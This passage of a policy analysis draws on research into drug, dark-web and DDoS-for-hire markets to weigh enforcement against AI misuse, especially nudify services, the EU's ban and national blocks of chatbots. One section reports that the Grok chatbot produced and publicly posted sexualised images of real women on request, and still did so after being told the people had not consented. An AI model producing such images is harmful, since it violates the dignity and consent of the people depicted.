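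Before then, sellers in China had been posting fentanyl directly to buyers in the United States. American police could not stop these shipments themselves, but the ban almost ended them, according to American officials. Chinese firms went on selling the chemicals used to make fentanyl, however, and Mexican criminal groups bought them, made the drug and smuggled it north. American deaths involving fentanyl and similar drugs rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021. The ban should not be blamed for this rise, because Mexican groups had been expanding before it and the pandemic probably made matters worse.

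Overdose deaths had been falling for more than a year when Brookings (2024) published an analysis in November 2024 saying that they had roughly doubled every eight years, whatever governments did. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov and colleagues, 2026) reports that deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and that the annual rate had dropped by more than a third by the end of 2024. Using American and Canadian government data and discussions on Reddit, Vangelov and colleagues suggest that a major disruption of supply caused much of the fall, possibly because of action by China's government. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became weaker and harder to find.

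The best argument for a supply shock is that deaths also fell in Canada at about the same time. A new treatment programme or policing strategy in the United States would not explain the Canadian decline. The evidence that China caused the shock is weaker. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced renewed cooperation against fentanyl in November 2023, after deaths had begun to fall, so their agreement can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) presented the research as a sign that diplomatic pressure had achieved more than decades of street arrests, which is a stronger claim than the "possibly" in the research.

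Others doubt that supply explains so much. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised the research but argued that there was no single cause. It also pointed to safer habits among users and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions another explanation, that many of the people at highest risk had already died. All of these could have contributed, and weaker fentanyl would have made naloxone more likely to work.

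The Chinese ban on the whole class of drugs is a better precedent for AI than the earlier bans on single drugs. A slightly retrained copy of a model would fall outside a rule against named models, but not outside a rule against any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as break into a bank's network unaided. Beijing's draft export list already describes technologies instead of naming products.

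### Where users of closed online drug markets went

Online drug markets resemble AI services more than street dealing does. Thousands of independent sellers advertise drugs on these websites, which users reach through software that hides their location. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, usually Bitcoin, and receive the drugs by post.

*Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) analyses 133 million Bitcoin transactions connected with 31 dark web markets between 2011 and 2019. Of these markets, 24 closed, 9 after police raids and 12 because the operators stole customers' money. After a closure, total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, and in half of the cases within three. About two-thirds of the users who moved went to the same new market, usually the largest one left.

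As with film piracy, closures put off casual users the most. The typical user who moved to another market had traded about ten times as much as the typical user who didn't ($3,883 against $387). The Bitcoin records don't show whether the people who left stopped taking drugs or went back to a street dealer.

In early July 2017 the FBI shut AlphaBay, then the largest market, without announcing it. American officials said it had 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers. Many of them fled to Hansa, a smaller market that the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, switched off the encryption of private messages and collected buyers' postal addresses. They closed it on July 20 and announced the operation.

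Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied who then arrived at Dream Market, which became the leading market. Its forum went from gaining about 20 users a day to more than 60. Of the 220 sellers who joined in July and August, 131 had traded on AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Two-thirds of these kept the same name and encryption key, so old customers could verify who they were. The other 89 had no known history. Their numbers rose just after the announcement about Hansa, which suggests that some were experienced sellers who had given up their reputations because they feared the police had identified them.

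Sellers who lose their reputation have to win customers again, so the deception may have hurt them more than an ordinary raid would have. But only a handful of the newcomers had sold only on Hansa, and there can't have been many such sellers to begin with because Hansa was small. Van Wegberg and Verburgh also watched Dream Market for only about two months after AlphaBay closed. We don't know whether buyers received fewer drugs.

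Sellers have since become better at moving to new markets. When police closed Archetyp in June 2025, it had about 3,200 sellers and over 600,000 users (Riehle, 2025, *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down*). Sarah Fares reports for the Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, that sellers were back on forums within hours, proving their identities with signed messages. Many moved to the market Abacus, which disappeared within weeks, probably with its customers' money. Fares would rather police targeted the forums and identity tools that let sellers regroup than closed one market after another.

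Police could copy the Hansa operation with a nudify service, since its customers also have to trust a website with their payments and the photographs they upload. They would face a harder ethical problem than the Dutch did, because keeping the service convincing would require them to continue making fake nude pictures of real people, many of them children. They could avoid making them by collecting requests for a few days while the site appeared to be slow.

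### Drugs run out, but model files do not

The 1995 closures brought relief because methamphetamine users ran out and had to buy more. Someone who has a model file can keep using it indefinitely, so deleting the model from every hub would bring no such relief.

Copying a model also costs almost nothing, so enforcement can raise only the cost of what surrounds it, such as powerful computers, skilled people and a way to collect money. The price model therefore fits services better than files. An operator that runs a model for customers needs computing power for every request, and if cloud companies and banks keep dropping it, the operator will have to charge more or accept lower profits. Schoolchildren may be much more sensitive to such a price rise than people addicted to cocaine, but nobody seems to have measured the elasticity. An extortionist who expects $2,000 from a victim is unlikely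 to care whether a fake picture costs $5 or $15.

AI supply is more concentrated than drug supply at the training stage. Any competent chemist with the right ingredients can make fentanyl, but only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, and most of those that publish the weights are Chinese. A government that persuaded all of them to keep a dangerous model private would prevent more harm than one that closed two ingredient suppliers.

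## Closing services or warning customers: evidence from attacks for hire

For $10 to $20 a month, anyone can use a website that floods another person's internet connection with junk traffic until it stops working. People in the trade call these sites booters because they boot victims offline. Most customers are young, have little technical skill and want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Some teenagers have also used the sites to disrupt school exams. Many booters operate from a different country than their customers. Buying or selling these attacks is illegal in most countries, though operators often claim that they only test how much traffic a server can handle.

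Unlike music pirates and gamblers, people who buy attacks from booters have a particular victim in mind, and no lawful company sells what they want. The same is true of a teenager who pays a nudify service for a fake picture of a classmate. Both kinds of service are cheap, require no skill from the customer and need computers to fill every order. Police have closed booters, arrested their operators and warned their customers. Researchers have counted attacks throughout, so their counts can be used to compare these measures.

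### Five years of attack records

Many booters bounce their traffic off other people's machines. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers at Cambridge run decoys that look like such servers. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy records the victim's address but doesn't send the flood.

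In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues analysed five years of these records, along with the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. They modelled the weekly number of recorded attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 roughly like this:

ln(expected attacks) = constant + 0.010 × week number + seasonal effects + effect of an event

The trend coefficient of 0.010 means that attacks were growing by about 1% a week, or 68% a year. The coefficient for the weeks after an FBI operation in December 2018 is −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, there were about a third fewer attacks in those weeks than expected from the trend and the season.

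The researchers looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction, then for events that might explain the falls. They found five such periods, each close to a police action or a court case. About a dozen of these events happened in those three years, so one or two of the matches could be coincidence. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall by its length to show how many weeks' worth of attacks were avoided.

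| Event | Attacks, compared with the prediction | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter marketplace, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the attack software Mirai, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
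| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks did not fall significantly after a British teenager, whose service had reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks, received a two-year sentence. The Mirai case seems to be an exception, but other events were disrupting the market at the time. If the eight-week fall in attacks linked to it began with the sentencing, it ended almost on the day of the FBI operation. Attacks may therefore have been unusually low before the FBI acted, so some of the fall credited to the operation may have had another cause.

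Webstresser was the largest booter when police closed it, but its customers soon found others. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The fall in attacks after the marketplace closed lasted longest, at 13 weeks, and the police seized nothing. An FBI agent called the owner of HackForums, where booters advertised and customers compared them, and the owner removed that section. The sellers scattered to small chat channels. In December 2016, during that period, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in an operation against booter customers. The model treats the whole fall as an effect of the section's removal, but fear of arrest may have contributed.

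The FBI's December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters. Some smaller ones also left the market, and the third large booter came to account for about 60% of the attacks that booters reported.

### Why operators ignore arrests

In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), Collier, Thomas and colleagues found that three of five arrest campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the 45 arrests, had no significant effect on attacks. They also interviewed nine people who ran booters, or attack-for-hire services. Those outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and operators generally assumed that people who got caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid.

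Seizing many sites at once worked better, partly because a few people did the technical work for the whole market. Most small booters resold attacks bought from larger ones, and one operator got 70% of his capacity this way. Maintaining the servers is dull work, and an operator who quit after the FBI seizures said it was no longer worth the risk.

Cutting off payments also hurt booters. PayPal closed accounts linked to them, and only 11% of customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators, but the small share of customers who switched strengthens the case for payment blocks against nudify services.

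### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts telling people that attacks for hire are illegal. Google showed the adverts to users in Britain aged 16 to 24 who searched for booters. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Gaming services usually match players from the same country, so attackers often live in the same country as their victims. Collier and colleagues could therefore look for an effect in attacks on British addresses. They put British and American attacks on a common scale and measured the slope of each trend.

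| Period | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the adverts | −0.1 | 6.8 |

During the advertising campaign, British attacks stopped growing while American attacks grew faster. Growth in Britain resumed a couple of months after the campaign ended. The adverts probably put off new customers more than existing ones, who didn't need to search for a service.

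The NCA was also visiting young people at home and running workshops for them, which may have caused some of the change. The adverts reached few people directly. In January 2018 they were shown about 12,700 times and clicked 517 times.

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested the idea more widely, using records from the same Cambridge machines. They examined seven campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Portugal in 2021 and 2022. Like the piracy studies, the paper used difference-in-differences, comparing these countries with similar European countries that ran no adverts.

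Five of the seven advertising campaigns had no clear effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The Portuguese result is doubtful because it disappeared or reversed when the researchers looked at individual weeks. Moneva and Leukfeldt concluded that the adverts were not clearly effective in the short term, so their study doesn't confirm the British result.

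The estimate for Sweden was a 3% rise, but the margin of error runs from roughly a 23% fall to a 38% rise, so a useful effect can't be ruled out. The campaigns also differed from the British one. Those outside the Netherlands also warned about hacking and spying software, and Google stopped the Norwegian adverts early over an alleged breach of its rules. Adverts might work only when young people also hear that the police are visiting customers at home.

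The wording of the adverts may matter as well. In a Dutch test, Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon found that messages about the social consequences of an attack drew more engagement than legal threats. That helps police choose adverts that people will notice, but clicking on one doesn't mean someone has decided against an attack.

Police have since warned customers on a much larger scale. In April 2026 police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to people they had identified as users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). If police had warned users in different countries in different months, in random order, researchers could have used the attack records to measure the effect.

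### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, the FBI and its partners seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, they seized the addresses of 11, nine of them for the second time. For *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the warning page that visitors to the seized sites saw, which let them count the visits.

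| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | About 20 hours | About 40 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for about six weeks | No significant change |

Operators could easily bring a site back by registering a similar domain name and pointing it at the same service. But the returned sites had 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals, even though many looked almost identical.

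Attacks recovered anyway, mostly because new small booters opened. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all reported attacks, stayed about the same size. A regulator who measured only visits to the seized sites and their replacements would have thought the operation had succeeded.

Even the 20 to 40% estimate may be too high. Vu and colleagues used four sets of attack records. Their model's coefficients imply falls of 39% and 43% in the two sets from decoy machines, which detect only attacks that bounce off other people's servers. The booters' own totals, which include every kind of attack, fell by about 13%. Attacks also often fall around Christmas without any police action, as two of the four sets showed in 2021. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

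The May seizures probably had less effect because the operators who were easiest to discourage had already left. The nine booters seized twice took a median of only one hour to get back online after registering a new address.

### Booters that the police made up

Before the December seizures, the NCA set up fake booter sites, expecting customers of the seized sites to find them. Anyone who registered got a warning instead of an attack, and police visited a few people at home. The NCA mainly wanted customers to distrust the next site they found, whereas the Dutch police had run the drug market Hansa to collect evidence.

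The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. On their busiest day, December 30, 2022, they had a third as many visits as all the seized and returned sites together, but interest largely faded within about a week. The NCA revealed the operation in March 2023, and users of HackForums began to warn one another about traps.

Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on the forum than five years earlier, when users mostly mocked the British police's lack of skill. They also saw fewer claims that booters were legal. These changes could outlast the six-week fall in attacks, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures, arrests and adverts.

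The market has survived these efforts. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that had already lost another web address in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). It called itself the longest-running service of its kind.

### What a nudify service has in common with a booter

The booter evidence, like the piracy studies, favours acting against many nudify services at once. It also suggests that police should target the forums, chat channels and search results through which customers find these services. Most services that return will probably have fewer customers, at least until new services open. The FBI's call to HackForums suggests that pressure on one well-chosen intermediary can achieve as much as many seizures.

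A fall of 20 to 40% for six weeks prevents as many attacks as stopping all of them for 1.2 to 2.4 weeks, or 2 to 5% of a year's attacks. Police would need eight or nine equally successful operations a year to keep attacks that low, and the May 2023 seizures suggest that repeated operations achieve less. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post by the researchers, argues that short disruptions still have value at busy times such as Christmas and school holidays. Even a few weeks of disruption might matter more for nudify services, because a pupil who is angry with a classmate may calm down before finding another site, and because a fake picture can do harm for years, while a typical booter attack lasts five to ten minutes.

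But nudify services may be easier to replace than booters. Small booters depend on a few large ones for their attacks, so closing a large one can disable its resellers. The operator of a nudify service can download an open-weight image model and rent computers from any cloud company that doesn't ask how they will be used.

Adverts are cheap enough to try even though the evidence for them is mixed. Many booter customers wrongly believed they were acting legally, and some nudify customers may make the same mistake. Police should run the adverts alone in some areas and with home visits in others, to learn whether the adverts or the visits deter customers.

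### Attackers who don't need a shop

Booter customers are easy to reach because few take precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a VPN or similar tool, and none came through Tor, the network that people use to reach dark web markets. By contrast, research on a service that disguises the origin of Bitcoin payments found that more than 60% of transactions came through anonymous connections.

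Closing a booter doesn't stop experts, who can build their own networks of hijacked computers. They also have no reason to search Google for how to launch an attack, so they wouldn't see police adverts there. The threat of punishment deters them less, because they are less likely than a teenager to be convicted and probably know it. The December 2022 seizures had no significant effect on attacks that send traffic straight to the victim, which usually need more skill and equipment than attacks that bounce it off other people's servers. After the 2018 operation, some booters apparently switched to direct attacks themselves.

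Vu and colleagues would count it as a success if only skilled attackers remained, since most of the harm in this market comes from the number of unskilled customers. The same is probably true of fake nude pictures in schools, but not of attacks on banks or the making of biological weapons.

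## What enforcement against AI misuse has shown so far

Nudify services provide the fullest record of enforcement against AI misuse, because regulators in several countries have acted against them, and two of those regulators have acted against the same company. Nobody keeps a running count of fake nude pictures, as researchers did for attacks for hire using decoy machines, so the evidence consists mostly of website visits, forum posts and regulators' announcements.

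### A company leaves Australia and Britain

In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent a formal warning to a company based in Britain whose nudify sites received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Pupils had used the sites to make explicit pictures of classmates. According to eSafety, the sites advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. The regulator threatened penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and two months later the company blocked Australians from using three services.

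eSafety kept the company's name secret to avoid advertising its sites. The news agency AFP understood it to be Itai Tech, according to The Star's *Sites allowing AI-generated child abuse images taken offline in Australia*. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had fined Itai Tech the week before.

The British case was about the age checks that the law requires of pornography sites, not about fake pictures. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) covers the site Undress.cc. The company ignored a formal request for information in June 2025 and answered only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision in September. Ofcom fined it £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for ignoring the request. The company paid and blocked visitors with British IP addresses, though a VPN can get round the block.

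Itai Tech was a relatively easy target for a nudify company because it had a known name and an address in the country that fined it. But Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had already found Itai Tech and two other companies listed on a group of nudify sites with near-identical designs, so action against one company may leave the others in business.

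The three Australian services later came back under a new owner, with the age checks that the regulator's rules require. These checks should keep out many of the pupils who had been using the sites, but they don't stop an adult from uploading a photograph of a colleague to make the same kind of picture.

Further rules took effect in March 2026, requiring AI services that can produce sexual material to keep children out. In its first action under them, eSafety ordered a service run from Argentina to comply within 14 days. According to eSafety (2026), the operator had not replied to earlier messages. On June 26 (MLex, *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says*, 2026), eSafety announced that a service with 50,000 Australian visits a month, apparently the Argentine one, had withdrawn along with two associated services. Australian visitors now see a blurred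 page and can't log in. According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, seven services that were once the most used in the country have either left or taken steps to comply.

That is a better result than the record of offshore casinos would suggest. One reason may be that Australia matters little to these businesses. Ten of the leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) by Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception. Losing 50,000 visits does an operator little harm. Giving up a market as large as the EU would do much more, so operators may try harder to stay there.

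### Did users stop or move?

eSafety predicted that the first withdrawal would have a "tangible impact" on the number of children harmed, but its announcements give no count of victims before and after. One figure suggests that some users moved. Australian traffic to the service run from Argentina rose sharply in the six months to March 2026, reaching nearly 40,000 visits a month. Itai Tech's services withdrew during those months. Even if all of those visits came from people who had lost the other sites, they would replace only about 40% of the 100,000 lost. Users could also have gone to sites that the regulator didn't mention, and the Argentine service might have grown anyway.

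The trade in nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools was growing worldwide. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found 31 sites with a total of 20.7 million visits in May 2025. In October 2026 the ten leading sites alone had more than 38 million. The exact growth rate is uncertain because the lists differ. The actions in Australia and Britain clearly did not shrink the world market, and could hardly have done so, because each cut off only one country's users.

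*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the most careful study of displacement, examined three forums where people share and request such pictures after two events in 2025. On April 28, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made publishing such pictures a federal crime. A week later MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed because a service provider had dropped it.

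For each site, the study compared the section that contained deepfakes with a mix of the site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match the deepfake section's weekly activity before the House vote. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the vote. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the study repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the affected one.

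| Section | Posts a week, compared with the stand-in | Stood out from every other section tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more | Yes, out of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | Yes, out of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | No |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | No |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | Yes, but out of only 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. There is good evidence that activity didn't fall, but weaker evidence that it moved. AI image tools improved quickly in 2025, which would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but had little effect on ordinary pornography. The comparison with ordinary pornography therefore probably understates how much the deepfake sections would have grown anyway. The rise on Website A also began in mid-March, before the House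 vote, and 4chan had just recovered from an outage of more than a week.

The size of the increase also suggests that displacement wasn't the only cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier near its end, its former users can't account for most of that gain.

The new law gave website operators until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to get pictures removed, but the study's data end in September 2025. The study therefore tested the effects of announcing a new crime and losing one site, before anyone had enforced the duty to remove pictures.

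The 4chan data show that determined users have little need for a commercial service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the requests section, and 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, such as wives, co-workers and classmates, and other users made the pictures on request. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, found links to downloadable models, dedicated nudify sites and general services such as Grok and Meta AI. Blocking the nudify sites closes only one of these sources, though probably the one a 14-year-old would find first.

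### The companies that nudify services depend on

Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, examined 85 nudify sites to see who kept them running. Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered pages for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, directly or through the intermediary Luxury Fintech. All of these firms have lawful businesses to protect. Orders to a few of them could disrupt dozens of sites at once, an approach the studies of piracy and booters recommend.

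The MrDeepfakes case shows that losing one supplier can help bring down a large site. It had more than 650,000 users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), and never recovered after losing a provider and its own data. No published study seems to have measured what happens when payment companies or sign-in services drop many nudify sites at once.

Enforcement against advertising has also been poor. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram between September and early December 2025. People also promote the tools on forums in return for referral rewards. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that 8.9% of users in six Reddit communities about sexual AI images had mentioned at least one commercial nudify app. Mentions of one leading app declined after its terms of service changed in October 2025, but most of the top promoters shared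 links for more than one app, so they can easily switch to promoting a rival.

App stores have been warned repeatedly. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). In October Apple tightened its rules on such apps (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules*). Days later, the campaign group Tech Transparency Project published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), which found that four test accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy could get 135 apps capable of producing nude or sexual images, whether or not parental controls were on. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads, so they must include popular photo and video editors that most people use for other things. Removing them completely would therefore burden many lawful users, and requiring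 the apps to add safeguards would be more suitable.

Apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones, as DeepSeek's did in South Korea. Search engines can similarly keep listing sites after they close. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, Google still listed records from sites that no longer existed. They recommend that search engines drop every result for a site once the authorities have seized it.

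### The first day of the EU's ban

The EU has gone further than Australia by banning the AI systems themselves. An amendment to its AI Act, in force since July 2026, prohibits systems that make realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, including to older systems.

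Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* explains how the ban divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider may not supply a system made to produce the banned material. It also may not supply a general system that will foreseeably produce the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make the material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

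The AI Act's ban covers careless general image services as well as nudify sites. But its condition about technical modification probably protects the developer of an open-weight image model that someone else has retrained to make nudes. A pupil who makes a nude picture of a classmate is probably outside the ban too, because the AI Act exempts purely personal use. That case falls to national criminal law, and another EU law gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing such pictures.

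On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still open to people in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have closed. More than 6 million of the 38 million visits in October came from the EU. The European Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they were preventing the spread of the tools.

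Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked access to nudifier sites from at least two EU countries and reported that nobody could verify the sites' safeguards. The Austrian green party Grüne (2026), whose MEP Lena Schilling had campaigned for the ban, said that none of the sites tested had effective safeguards and that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported that the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines, with a deadline of January 8, 2027.

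One day of data is too little to judge a ban, but it gives researchers a good baseline. Over the next year, they can track whether visits from the EU (6 million that day) fall relative to visits from elsewhere (32 million). They would need to allow for VPN use, as with gambling traffic.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Nudify sites have few lawful uses. Researchers studying the effects of blocking a general AI service have mostly looked at Italy. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on April 28.

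*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release new software. The difference then disappeared. Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor network, was about 9% higher that week.

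*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) revised that finding, using a larger sample of more than 36,000 users and other measures of output. The ban had no general effect on experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing errors. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, so novices may have spent a long time on its mistakes.

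A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. It also explains why VPNs make all such estimates too small: if some supposedly blocked users still have access, the average for the whole group understates the effect on those who lost it.

These results differ even in the direction of the effect, and they cover a few days around Easter. The banned product was also much weaker than what programmers use now, so a similar ban today would probably disrupt more work. None of the three studies looked at misuse, which was not the regulator's concern. Their best-supported lesson for AI policy is that some people started looking for a way around the block on the first working day.

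### Scientists who use ChatGPT where it is unavailable

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China also blocks it. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions keep scientists from using it. The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", which made the polished abstracts easier to detect.

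They then ran the software on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. By August 2023, about 12.6% showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access to it. A bias against writing from those countries doesn't explain the gap, because the software rarely flagged papers from before ChatGPT's release. On the larger server, which hosts physics and computing papers, it was also no more likely to flag those earlier papers if they came from restricted countries. The gap appeared before China's first major domestic chatbot opened to the public.

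Higher use in restricted countries doesn't mean that a ban increases use. More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, where many scientists write in a second language and so have more reason to want help. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. But nobody knows how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been freely available.

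Scientists are also unusually well placed to get around a restriction, because they are educated, they have colleagues abroad, and one person with an account can polish a whole laboratory's papers. The study is strong evidence that geographical restrictions fail against skilled people who want the service, and criminal groups are probably more like those scientists than schoolchildren are.

### Blocks as a threat

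A block can reduce harm as a barrier, if people stop using the service and don't replace it with something as bad, or as a bargaining threat, if the supplier changes its product to get the market back. The formula b × (1 − d × r) describes the barrier effect. The two effects need separate tests because a block that many people evade can still lead the supplier to change its product. The supplier loses advertisers, business customers and casual users, even if the most determined users keep coming through VPNs.

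Italy's action against ChatGPT worked by putting pressure on OpenAI, which answered the regulator's concerns within a month. The company offered users more information about their data and a way to keep their conversations out of training. These changes protected users whether or not they had used a VPN during the ban.

Regulators have had mixed results with DeepSeek's chatbot. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea the company gave way to the regulator, suspending new downloads in February and revising its privacy terms before returning to the app stores in late April.

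From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the site, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Not all of these images showed nudity, but the figure suggests that one mainstream service with weak safeguards can rival the sites dedicated to making fake nudes.

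X first limited Grok's image editing to paying customers. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day and the Philippines later that week. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. All three countries restored access within about three weeks of blocking it.

The blocks were only one of the pressures behind the change. Britain's Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations, and advertisers and politicians in several large markets were complaining. Indonesia and Malaysia may have mattered mainly because they acted first. The change was also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok a few weeks later could still get sexualised pictures of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent. A regulator that lifts a block in return for a promise therefore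 has to keep testing the product.

### South Korea punishes the viewer

South Korea has gone furthest in punishing users. In August 2024 journalists exposed Telegram channels in which young people shared fake nude pictures of pupils, teachers and soldiers. The police began a crackdown on August 28, and parliament passed a new law within a month. Since October 16, 2024, anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches a sexual deepfake has faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. The maximum sentence for making one rose to seven years.

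Police recorded more cases after the law took effect, whereas a simple theory of deterrence would predict fewer. They recorded 156 cases in 2021, 160 in 2022, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024, then about 1,550 in the 12 months to October 2025, after the law took effect. Of the 682 people they arrested in 2024, 548 were teenagers.

Recorded cases depend on how many offences people commit and on how many of those the police learn about:

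recorded cases = offences × share that police record

Suppose people commit 10,000 offences a year and the police record 2% of them, or 200 cases. During a crackdown, victims learn from the publicity that the police will listen, officers search Telegram channels, and the share of offences recorded rises to 15%. If the new law also deters a fifth of offences, 8,000 remain and the police record 1,200 of them. Recorded crime rises sixfold in a year when actual crime falls by 20%.

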